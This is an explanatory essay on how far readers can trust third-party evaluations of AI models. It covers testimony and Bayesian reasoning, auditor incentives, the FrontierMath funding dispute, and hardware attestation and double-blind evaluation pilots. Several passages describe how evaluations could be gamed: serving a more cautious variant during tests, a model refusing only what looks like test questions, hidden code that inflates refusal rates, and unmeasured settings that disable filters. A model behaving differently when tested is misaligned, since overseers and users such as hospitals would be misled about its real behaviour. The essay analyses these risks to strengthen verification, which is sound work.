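An evaluator can be skilled and honest and still have no way of knowing part of what it reports. Goldman imagines someone in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a person nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may know a lot about cars and believe every description, but has no way of knowing what is driving past.

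Trust in testimony depends on the speaker's competence, sincerity and position to know. For Model K, competence means the evaluator can write good questions, run them properly and grade the answers. Sincerity means it reports what it found, including unwelcome results. Whether it is in a position to know varies from one statement in the report to the next.

| Statement | The evaluator's usual source |
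|---|---|
| The endpoint returned these answers | Its own records |
| 98% of the answers were refusals | Its own grading |
| The March release of Model K gave the answers | The developer's label |
| The standard filters were on | The developer's word, perhaps with some probing |
| Customers receive the same system | The developer's word about what it does now or will do later |

The evaluator knows the answers and the refusal rate first-hand. The other statements relay what the developer said, and an evaluator's reputation for careful grading does not make those statements more reliable. Courts have special rules for relayed statements, partly because questioning the person who repeats one usually does little to show whether it is true.

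A report's wording can hide the difference between what the evaluator observed and what the developer told it. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, a plain assertion presents something as true without qualifying how sure the speaker is. "The March release of Model K refused 98% of requests" is a plain assertion, but the evaluator may have no independent grounds for saying that the model it tested was the March release. If the report instead says "An endpoint that the developer identified as the March release refused 98% of requests," the evaluator knows every part of the statement to be true. This wording also shows readers where to ask for more evidence.

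### Putting numbers on a label

Suppose that before reading the report, the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the tested and deployed systems are the same. The evaluator then states that they are. How much the hospital should change its estimate depends on how often the evaluator would say this if the systems differed.

Suppose that when the systems match, an evaluator who relies on the developer's label says "same" 95% of the time and mixes up its notes or declines to comment the other 5%. When the systems differ, it says "same" 50% of the time, because the developer admits the difference in half of those cases and keeps the usual label in the other half. These percentages are invented, but the method works for any others.

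Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × P(says "same" | match) / P(says "same" | no match)

The vertical bar means "given that". For the evaluator with the label, the new odds are 4 × 0.95/0.50 = 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 88%. The hospital's estimate of the chance that the systems differ falls only from 20% to about 12%.

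Now suppose the evaluator can check for itself whether the systems match, and so wrongly says "same" in only 1% of cases where they differ, down from 50%. The new odds that they match are 4 × 0.95/0.01 = 380 to 1, a probability of about 99.7%. The evaluator is still just as likely to say "same" when the systems do match, so all of the improvement comes from the drop in false statements.

The check matters most to readers who start out suspicious:

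| Hospital's initial confidence in a match | After a report relying on the label | After a report with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 96% |
| 50% | 66% | 99% |
| 80% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.9% |

A hospital that already trusts the developer learns little from the label, and one that distrusts the developer stays unconvinced because the developer supplied the label. With the check, even a distrustful hospital ends up fairly confident.

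The 1% has to cover every way in which the evaluator could wrongly say "same", including lying about having checked. Suppose one evaluator in twenty always says "same" without checking. The chance of a false "same" then rises from 1% to about 6%, and a hospital that started out 80% confident ends up about 98.5% confident instead of 99.7%. That is still much better than relying on the label, but most of the remaining doubt now comes from the evaluator's possible dishonesty.

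### A second evaluator with the same label

A cautious hospital might look for a second evaluator who also says that the systems match. Goldman shows that a second opinion can add nothing at all, even when both experts are fairly reliable. Let H be the claim that the systems match, and let X and Y be evaluators who both assert it. The strength of their combined evidence is the product of two ratios:

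P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H)

and

P(Y says H | X says H, and H) / P(Y says H | X says H, and not H)

The upper ratio measures the evidence the hospital gets from X alone, and the lower one measures what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, Y's ratio equals 1 and the second opinion changes nothing. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

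Two evaluators who copy the same developer's label are like the followers, and the developer is like their guru. The hospital is 88% confident after the first report, and it is still 88% confident after the second, or even the tenth, if they all repeat that label. If each evaluator had independent evidence of the same strength, two reports would raise the hospital's confidence to about 94%, and ten to more than 99.9%.

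In practice a second evaluator might add a little, because it could notice something odd. If it would spot and report 2% of the mismatches that the first evaluator missed, the hospital's confidence rises from 88.4% to 88.6%. The second report may be much more useful on other points. For example, if the second evaluator finds a refusal rate of 97% on a separate set of harmful questions, that is good evidence that the first evaluator correctly measured whatever was behind the endpoint.

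The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A dependent opinion can carry weight if the follower chooses carefully whom to follow. Suppose the second evaluator has worked with many developers and refuses to repeat labels from those it has caught giving wrong ones. Its willingness to accept this label is then some evidence that the label is right. In Goldman's terms, Y would be more likely to agree when H is true than when H is false, so the ratio would exceed 1. Goldman's algebra still holds, but an evaluator's use of the developer's label does not by itself show that the evaluator adds nothing.

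Assuming that evaluators are independent is riskier. Goldman discusses the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts as independent and count how many agree. Goldman answers that people in the same field commonly share influences, and that novices often know this. Readers of AI evaluations have an even better reason not to rely on such a count, because they can usually see that every evaluator got the model's name from the same company.

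### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An AI evaluator's sincerity is hard to study, because outsiders rarely learn what the evaluator should have reported. Sincerity is easier to study in pollution audits, because a second team can measure the same factory. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that used such repeat measurements.

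Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they choose and pay. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants in the trial's control group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

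The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers made four changes to how about half of them were audited. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

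To see how auditors behaved under the old arrangements, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at some control plants. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of control plants as within the legal limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

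The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new arrangements. These firms presumably had the same skills in both places, so better incentives are a more likely explanation than better auditors. Plants under the new arrangements also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, though the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

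These figures show how reliable the auditors' reports were. In the control group, the colleges found about 56% of readings compliant, while auditors reported about 85%, so even if the auditors never mislabelled a compliant reading, a report of "compliant" was correct at most 66% of the time. Under the new arrangements, the colleges found about 62% compliant and auditors reported about 67%, which raises that maximum to about 92%. The auditors measured the same pollutants with the same methods, but readers could rely on their reports much more.

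The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise when they began. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Rechecking would be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. An engineering college could take its own instruments to a chimney, but a second AI evaluator has to ask the developer for access, and the developer may again choose which model answers. Gujarat's ordinary audits had a similar weakness. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for that day, and even an honest auditor's accurate reading would then not reflect the plant's usual emissions.

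### OpenAI and FrontierMath

AI evaluation has had its own dispute over undisclosed interests. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

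The details emerged in January 2025, after a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not get. Under the contract, Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3.

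Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised for the secrecy. In a reply to the LessWrong post, he wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Another commenter pointed out that a company could use the problems to choose between versions of a model without ever training on them.

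None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. The contract left Epoch AI free to test any model on the problems and publish the results, which is a valuable protection. Epoch AI's lead mathematician also rightly distinguished what he believed from what Epoch AI could know. He said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

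The late disclosure mattered because it kept readers from weighing the evidence properly. OpenAI had itself run the test that produced the 25% score, on problems it owned. A reader who thought no AI company had the answers would have treated the score as the result of a private test.

### Payment and access in 2025 and 2026

The developer commissioned the test itself in the FrontierMath contract, which is unusual. More often the evaluator brings its own test and the developer controls access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" to a company's own work. Evaluators usually write their own questions and grade the answers themselves, but they can still depend on the developer for money, time and access to the model.

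Developers can put pressure on evaluators without paying them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. It added that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. These disclosures make METR look less independent than a competitor that discloses nothing, so a careful reader should ask the competitor the same questions before preferring it.

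The developer also decides how much time evaluators get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. A rushed evaluator, however sincere, has less time to notice that the endpoint is behaving strangely or to question the label it was given. If a report does not disclose confidentiality terms or a developer's right to review drafts, readers cannot tell whether the absence of criticism means there was nothing to criticise.

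Closer access can help an evaluator learn more about a model, but it can also make the evaluator's independence more doubtful. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Depending on the terms, they may be able to see which weights are running. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as part of a separate business relationship, and neither firm addressed the potential conflict in its press release. A hospital might reasonably trust such an evaluator more to confirm which model is running, but less to publish bad news about it.

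*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a remedy that resembles part of the Gujarat trial. AI companies would pay a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this would cost a leading company roughly $10 million to $50 million. The plan would also rotate evaluators who work with a single company.

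The proposal would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but the Gujarat evidence suggests that this would not be enough. Rotation was already compulsory there when auditors were filing false reports. Duflo and colleagues argue that fixed pay and random assignment work best with independent rechecks, because without them a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. A fund for AI evaluation would need money for repeat tests and, above all, a right of access that did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

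### Whether reputation keeps evaluators honest

Evaluators can reply that they need less supervision because their business depends on being believed. An evaluator caught endorsing a bad result may lose the trust of all its readers. Developers should care too, since a favourable report is unlikely to persuade anyone if the evaluator has a poor reputation. Evaluators and developers expect to deal with each other for years, so both have more to lose than to gain from one dishonest report.

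FrontierMath gives this argument some support. The criticism was public and quick, Epoch AI apologised within weeks, and it promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start. But it took a contractor with inside knowledge to start the criticism.

Plants in Gujarat needed a report showing compliance and had little use for an accurate one. As Duflo and colleagues point out, an auditor in such a market gains from a reputation for leniency. Repeated dealings strengthened this incentive, because an auditor who pleased a plant could hope for more work from it.

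Whether an AI evaluator profits more from a reputation for rigour or for leniency depends on who the report is for. A developer has good reason to hire a demanding evaluator if hospitals read reports closely and buy from developers who do so, but if it only needs a report to satisfy a rule, the cheapest lenient evaluator will do. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which would strengthen evaluators against developers. But a legal requirement may not be enough, since Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

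An evaluator's fear of losing its good reputation also depends on the chance of being caught. If an unjustified favourable statement would win it a contract worth $200,000 in profit, and exposure would cost it $2 million in future business, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. The chance may be much higher than that for a claim about what a released model can do, because thousands of users will soon try the model. It may be close to zero when the claim is about which weights produced the answers, as long as the developer keeps the records.

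An evaluator that only repeats a false label risks even less, because if this is discovered, it can say, often truthfully, that it relied on the developer in good faith.

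## How secure hardware can vouch for a test

An evaluator would no longer have to rely on the developer's label for the model if the machine that ran the test could show which software and weights it had loaded. Some processors can do much of this. They set aside a secure enclave, an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, and sign a report, called a hardware attestation, that contains a digest of the software loaded there.

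Trask and colleagues explain that enclaves guard against the owner of a rented computer reading the customer's data, or running a different program from the one the customer asked for and sending back false results. In an AI evaluation, running a different program would break the loading link, for example if the developer substituted a more cautious variant of Model K during the test.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

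At the factory, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Outsiders need this certificate to verify that a genuine chip signed the report.

When the machine starts, it measures its software by computing a digest of each layer before running it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose permanent, read-only code measures the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which could in turn measure an application. A tampered bootloader might report false digests for the layers above it, but it cannot hide its own digest, because the read-only code has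 already recorded it.

A genuine report can still be out of date. A developer could save one from a day when Model K's standard filters were on and send it again after turning them off. To prevent this kind of replay, the person checking sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in what it signs. The checker can then recognize an old report because it doesn't contain the new number.

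The report also has to come from the machine that will receive the questions. Otherwise the operator could show a report from a genuine enclave and pass the questions to another computer. In the system Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. Anyone who encrypts a message with that key knows that only this enclave can decrypt it.

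Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, reduces the check to whether the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, whether the digest matches one the checker already trusts, and whether the nonce is the one the checker just sent. If all three hold, the checker has good evidence that the approved software started in a genuine enclave.

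The reference value is the digest a checker expects to see. Anyone can compute it if the software is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Customers don't have to compile the code themselves, because one outsider who gets a different digest and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution. The source code also has to be safe. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the measurement and change the program, so enclave software usually has remote login removed.

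### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, to give the field a common vocabulary. Its main roles fit Model K as follows:

| Role | Task | For Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The machine running the test or the service |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip manufacturer |
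| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected digests | The developer, or anyone who can rebuild the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | The evaluator, or a security firm |
| Relying party | Decides whether to act on the verifier's result | The hospital |

One organisation can fill several roles. A hospital with enough expertise could be its own verifier, but most would have to use someone else's result. The developer could have the evidence checked once and show the result to every customer, much as a traveller shows a passport. Or the hospital could forward the evidence to a verifier it chooses, as an employer orders a background check. Birkholz and colleagues say the choice depends on the use. A hospital that distrusts the developer should forward the evidence, because otherwise the developer picks the verifier.

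### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI safety tests on this kind of hardware. They assume that the developer will not share the weights, that the auditor will show the test code and questions only to a regulator, and that neither trusts the owner of the computer. The design has six security goals:

1. Model verifiability: the attestation includes digests of the weights and of the code that runs them.
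2. Audit verifiability: the attestation ties the result to an approved version of the test.
3. Confidentiality: the weights and the test data both stay secret.
4. Transparency: the digests of the enclave software, the model and the test are public, with build steps that others can verify.
5. Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
6. Output verifiability: a user can confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

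The developer may first need a smaller version of the model, since some enclaves have too little memory for the full one. An enclave starts, creates its keys and publishes its report. The developer checks the report, encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and uploads them. The enclave makes a quantised copy, returns it encrypted, and signs a statement linking the digests of the original and the copy. That statement goes into a public log.

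The audit takes place in a new enclave. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's report, and then the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps either side's code from interfering with the measurements. It publishes only one overall result, with a signed statement of which model and test produced it, and then shuts down. In the paper's pseudocode, the signature covers the digests of the model and test but not the result. This looks like a slip, because according to the text the statement covers all three. If a system were built exactly as printed, someone could attach a false score to a genuine signature.

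Customers use the model through a third enclave, whose own report includes the earlier statements from the log. When the developer loads the weights, the enclave computes their digest and shuts down if it differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model's digest, the question, the answer and the audit result. If Model K recommended a dangerous dose to a nurse, the hospital could use that record to show which weights produced the advice. Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need protection against replays, which the published procedures omit.

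The preparation step is less convincing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could serve the full model and rely on the audit of the quantised copy as a valid approximation. But the signed statement shows only that the copy was made from the full model, not that the two behave alike. The prototype's scores suggest that whether they do depends on the property being tested.

### What the prototype cost

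The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with public weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers quantised the model to 4 bits and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, news summaries, and user messages that might draw toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the quantised model without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S graphics chip (GPU).

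| | Enclave | No enclave, same cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. Compared with the ordinary processor, the enclave slowed the work by only about 10% and roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine.

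An evaluator could still easily afford the test. A thousand requests with 200-token answers would cost about $12 and take 30 hours in the enclave, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the GPU. But each answer would take nearly two minutes, which is too slow for a service that customers use.

The enclave made little difference to the scores. The quantised model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly inside it and 52.6% outside, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small gaps to the random choice of words. The 16-bit model scored 58.9%, which they explain by its greater precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in. An audit of the quantised copy would therefore have understated the full model's accuracy by more than seven points. Its toxicity result would have been close to the full model's, with 12 toxic replies in 500 instead of 13.

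Larger models need enclaves that include GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that these could cut the overhead to as little as 5 times the normal cost. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but they take that figure from a publication by Nvidia staff on the company's H100 chip.

A GPU is a separate device, so the weights have to travel to it from the main processor without becoming readable on the way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes several solutions. The GPU can have its own enclave and hold the only key, so that the rest of the computer only passes along encrypted data. The processor and the GPU can also each have an enclave, with an encrypted link between them. If the GPU lacks these features, the processor's enclave can be extended to include it. The paper does not cover links between GPUs, although the largest models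 run on many at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology they considered did not support using several GPUs together.

### A digest that outsiders cannot interpret

With public software, a matching digest is informative because anyone can read the code behind it. Only the developer can compute the digest of secret weights, so the developer has to supply the reference value. As Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit*, a verifier can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave).

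Suppose Model K's developer tells the hospital that the digest of the March release begins with 7c41, and the enclave reports a digest that begins the same way. The match shows that the developer loaded the file whose digest it supplied. It doesn't show that the file is the March release, that the model refuses harmful requests, or even that the file contains a language model. If the developer had supplied the digest of the cautious variant and loaded that instead, the digests would also have matched.

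The digest may also cover less than it appears to. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns about poorly designed digests of weights. A developer who wants to hide a model's internal structure might leave the arrangement of the weights out of the digest. Two models with quite different properties could then share a digest without anyone having broken the hash function.

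Unmeasured settings are another likely gap. If Model K's server has a start-up option that turns off the filters, and the machine does not measure that option, the hospital sees the same digest whether the filters are on or off. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized unmeasured settings like this when it audited the design of WhatsApp's private AI service. Even a complete measurement covers the machine only as it started, and a flaw in the operating system could let someone alter files later. One company, Tinfoil, measures a configuration file along with the software and has the first program that runs enforce what the file requires.

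### Linking a test result to a running model

Computer scientists have worked for about two decades on property-based attestation, which certifies that software has some property instead of only identifying the software. Earlier schemes required either someone to inspect the software or a published list of acceptable versions. Imamura proposes having an enclave inspect the software, so that the developer's secrets stay protected and the hospital doesn't have to trust the developer's reference value.

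For an ordinary program, the developer sends the secret source code to two enclaves whose own software is public. One compiles the code and signs a certificate linking the digest of the source to the digest of the compiled program. The other tests the code and signs a certificate linking the same source digest to the test results. The developer then installs the program and gives both certificates to the verifier.

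The verifier asks the running machine for a fresh attestation and gets the digest of the program the machine is running. It checks that the two certificates come from genuine enclaves running the public compiling and testing software. If the program's digest matches the one in the compiling certificate, and both certificates list the same source and build settings, the verifier can conclude, without seeing the source or the program, that the program came from source code that produced those test results.

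Weights need no compiling, so Model K requires only two documents. The testing enclave puts the private questions to the model and signs a certificate:

(digest of weights: 7c41…, digest of test, refusal rate: 98%)

Later, the hospital connects to the service. The service runs in another enclave on public server software, which computes the digest of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the attestation:

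(digest of server software, digest of weights: 7c41…, hospital's nonce)

The server software is public, so the verifier can confirm that it computes the digest correctly. The two digests of the weights match, so the hospital is using the same model that refused 98% of the test requests.

The hospital still doesn't know whether 7c41 is the March release, but it no longer needs to. As long as the hospital checks each connection, a developer who gets a better score by submitting the cautious variant must also serve that variant, because no other file has the same digest. To cover the whole configuration, the certificate and the attestation would also need digests of the system prompt, the filters and the settings.

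Any update to the weights breaks the match, so the developer would have to run the test again. An enclave could do this automatically if the evaluator agreed to let the questions be reused.

Imamura has only sketched this use. His prototype ran an off-the-shelf security scanner on Python programs inside an enclave without a GPU. It produced certificates but did not match them to a running service. However, the scheme for language models relies on similar steps, and Schnabl and colleagues had already tied a model's digest to a test score.

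Matching digests would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because its cars ran the same software in the official test as on the road. Model K could likewise have learned to refuse anything that looks like a test question, and the digest of its weights would be the same in testing and in use. Keeping the questions from the developer makes this harder but does not rule it out, because test questions often have a recognisable style. A developer could also run many tests and show customers only the favourable certificates.

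Attesting one enclave also cannot show a regulator that every copy of Model K is safe. Gloria Z points out that the same computer could run a second enclave with a different model and no monitoring, and that the first enclave could not detect it. The hospital can protect itself by checking the enclave it is talking to, but a regulator would have to account for all of the developer's computers.

### Whom the hospital still has to trust

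The chip manufacturer is the hardest party to avoid trusting. Anyone who obtains its certification keys could sign a report for software that never ran, even without a chip. The manufacturer also keeps the lowest layers of a processor's software secret, so outsiders cannot inspect them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so a machine's operator cannot tamper with them to deceive one hospital. They also argue that the operator and the manufacturer would usually have to collude to cheat, which many customers will think unlikely. These arguments hold for flaws in the shared software, but someone with a stolen certification key could forge a report for just one customer.

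Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can pick one to trust. A forger would have to defeat every enclave to fool a reader who required all the results to agree. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the weights and questions, and one faulty enclave could leak both.

The hospital also depends on whoever wrote the measured software, because an enclave will run and sign a faulty program just as it would a sound one. If the evaluator's grading program counts empty replies as refusals, the certificate for Model K will be genuine but the 98% will be wrong. Bicakci makes a similar point about public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Attestation could show an applicant which model and scoring rules the agency used, but not that the score was fair. The evaluator could publish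 the grading program while keeping the questions private, which would let others look for mistakes in the program. Outsiders cannot judge secret questions, so for those the hospital still needs an evaluator with a good record.

Few hospitals can check a signed report themselves, so most must rely on a verifier. A careless verifier might accept an old report, or miss that the manufacturer has withdrawn support for a version of the enclave software because of a flaw. Imamura notes that certificates issued under a withdrawn version become invalid, and that the developer must repeat the audit on repaired machines. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party, such as a hospital, could first request an attestation from the verifier's own computer. That would show that nobody had altered the verifier's software, but the hospital would still have to trust whoever chose the reference values.

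Finally, it matters who holds the machine, because researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated the protections of current enclaves. Imamura argues that a neutral company should host the testing enclave, one with no reason to forge certificates for the developer or steal its weights. He thinks cloud providers are natural candidates, because they keep strangers out of their data centres and often do not disclose the locations.

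That works well for a small developer who rents computers from a large cloud company, but less well when the cloud company is also the developer, as Google was when Trask and colleagues tested one of its Gemini models on Google's cloud. A host with a stake in the result could attack its own machine without the chip manufacturer's help. The hospital would then be trusting the developer again, though tampering with a processor takes far more effort than sending out a wrong label and is much harder to pass off as a mistake.

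## Trials of double-blind evaluation, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several organisations have tested enclaves for double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions. The first trials used a public model and public questions, and trials in 2026 used confidential material.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and from the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes it as a simulation. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of confidential questions.

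Each organisation set up a server that held its real asset, either the model or the data, and a mock version in the same format. A researcher on either side could write test code using the mocks, without seeing the real model or data. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Once both had approved, an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud received the model and the data over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

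This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the work. The post gives no figure for the time each organisation took to get internal permission. Half an hour is short for one evaluation, but the parties would have to review the code again whenever either of them changed it.

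The trial left several problems unsolved. The researcher could see GPT-2's full internal structure, which the developer of a secret model would want to hide. The test used a single enclave, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. Participants found the security checks too technical and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

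Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, cited this work in a policy brief on evaluation under the EU AI Act, and OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* treated the citation as support for the technology's viability. The rehearsal is weak evidence for that because, although it showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, neither had to trust the enclave with anything valuable.

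### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot involving Google DeepMind. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it.

AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The data providers worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and even MLCommons' working groups had little access to the questions. The Singapore institute wrote a private set of prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

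The organisers call the pilot a world first, but only for testing a leading company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. Three weeks earlier, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the two organisations had launched a service for testing medical AI models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

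Trask and colleagues set out the procedure for the language model in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its questions and test code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them rents an enclave with a GPU. Whoever does so can switch it off, but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digest of its software and checks it.
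4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

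The real weights and questions enter the enclave before the final approval, but the enclave's software, OpenMined's PySyft, runs no code on them until both sides agree. Both sides must therefore trust PySyft, which is open source.

### Approving code that neither side can fully read

The sixth step is difficult because the code that runs a model can reveal trade secrets even without the weights. The evaluator's test code may be sensitive too. But if each side hides its code, neither can easily tell whether the other's program will copy secrets out of the enclave.

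Trask and colleagues observe that even a secret program consists of small, public operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. Only the way the developer combines them is secret. The developer can therefore hide the combination while a checking tool confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data over a network or save it where another program could send it, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions.

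This check reveals much less about what the hidden code computes. Model K's developer could add a few lines of arithmetic that make a refusal more likely, using only operations on the approved list. The evaluator's questions would stay secret, but the measured refusal rate would be higher than the ordinary model's. To rule this out, the hospital would need evidence that the same hidden code also runs in the service it buys.

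The pilot left some of Google's code uninspected and unchecked. Gemini's software includes proprietary components, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would be too much work for this project. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The paper does not give the amount of code involved.

That weakens the claim by Isaac and colleagues that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues themselves warn that a program the user cannot inspect might copy the user's data out of an enclave. Google would have had little to gain from planting such a program in a project its partners were examining. An accidental leak is easier to imagine, such as a logging routine copying a question into an error report. The rest of the enclave's software might have stopped the report from leaving, but AVERI could not confirm from the code alone that no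 such routine existed.

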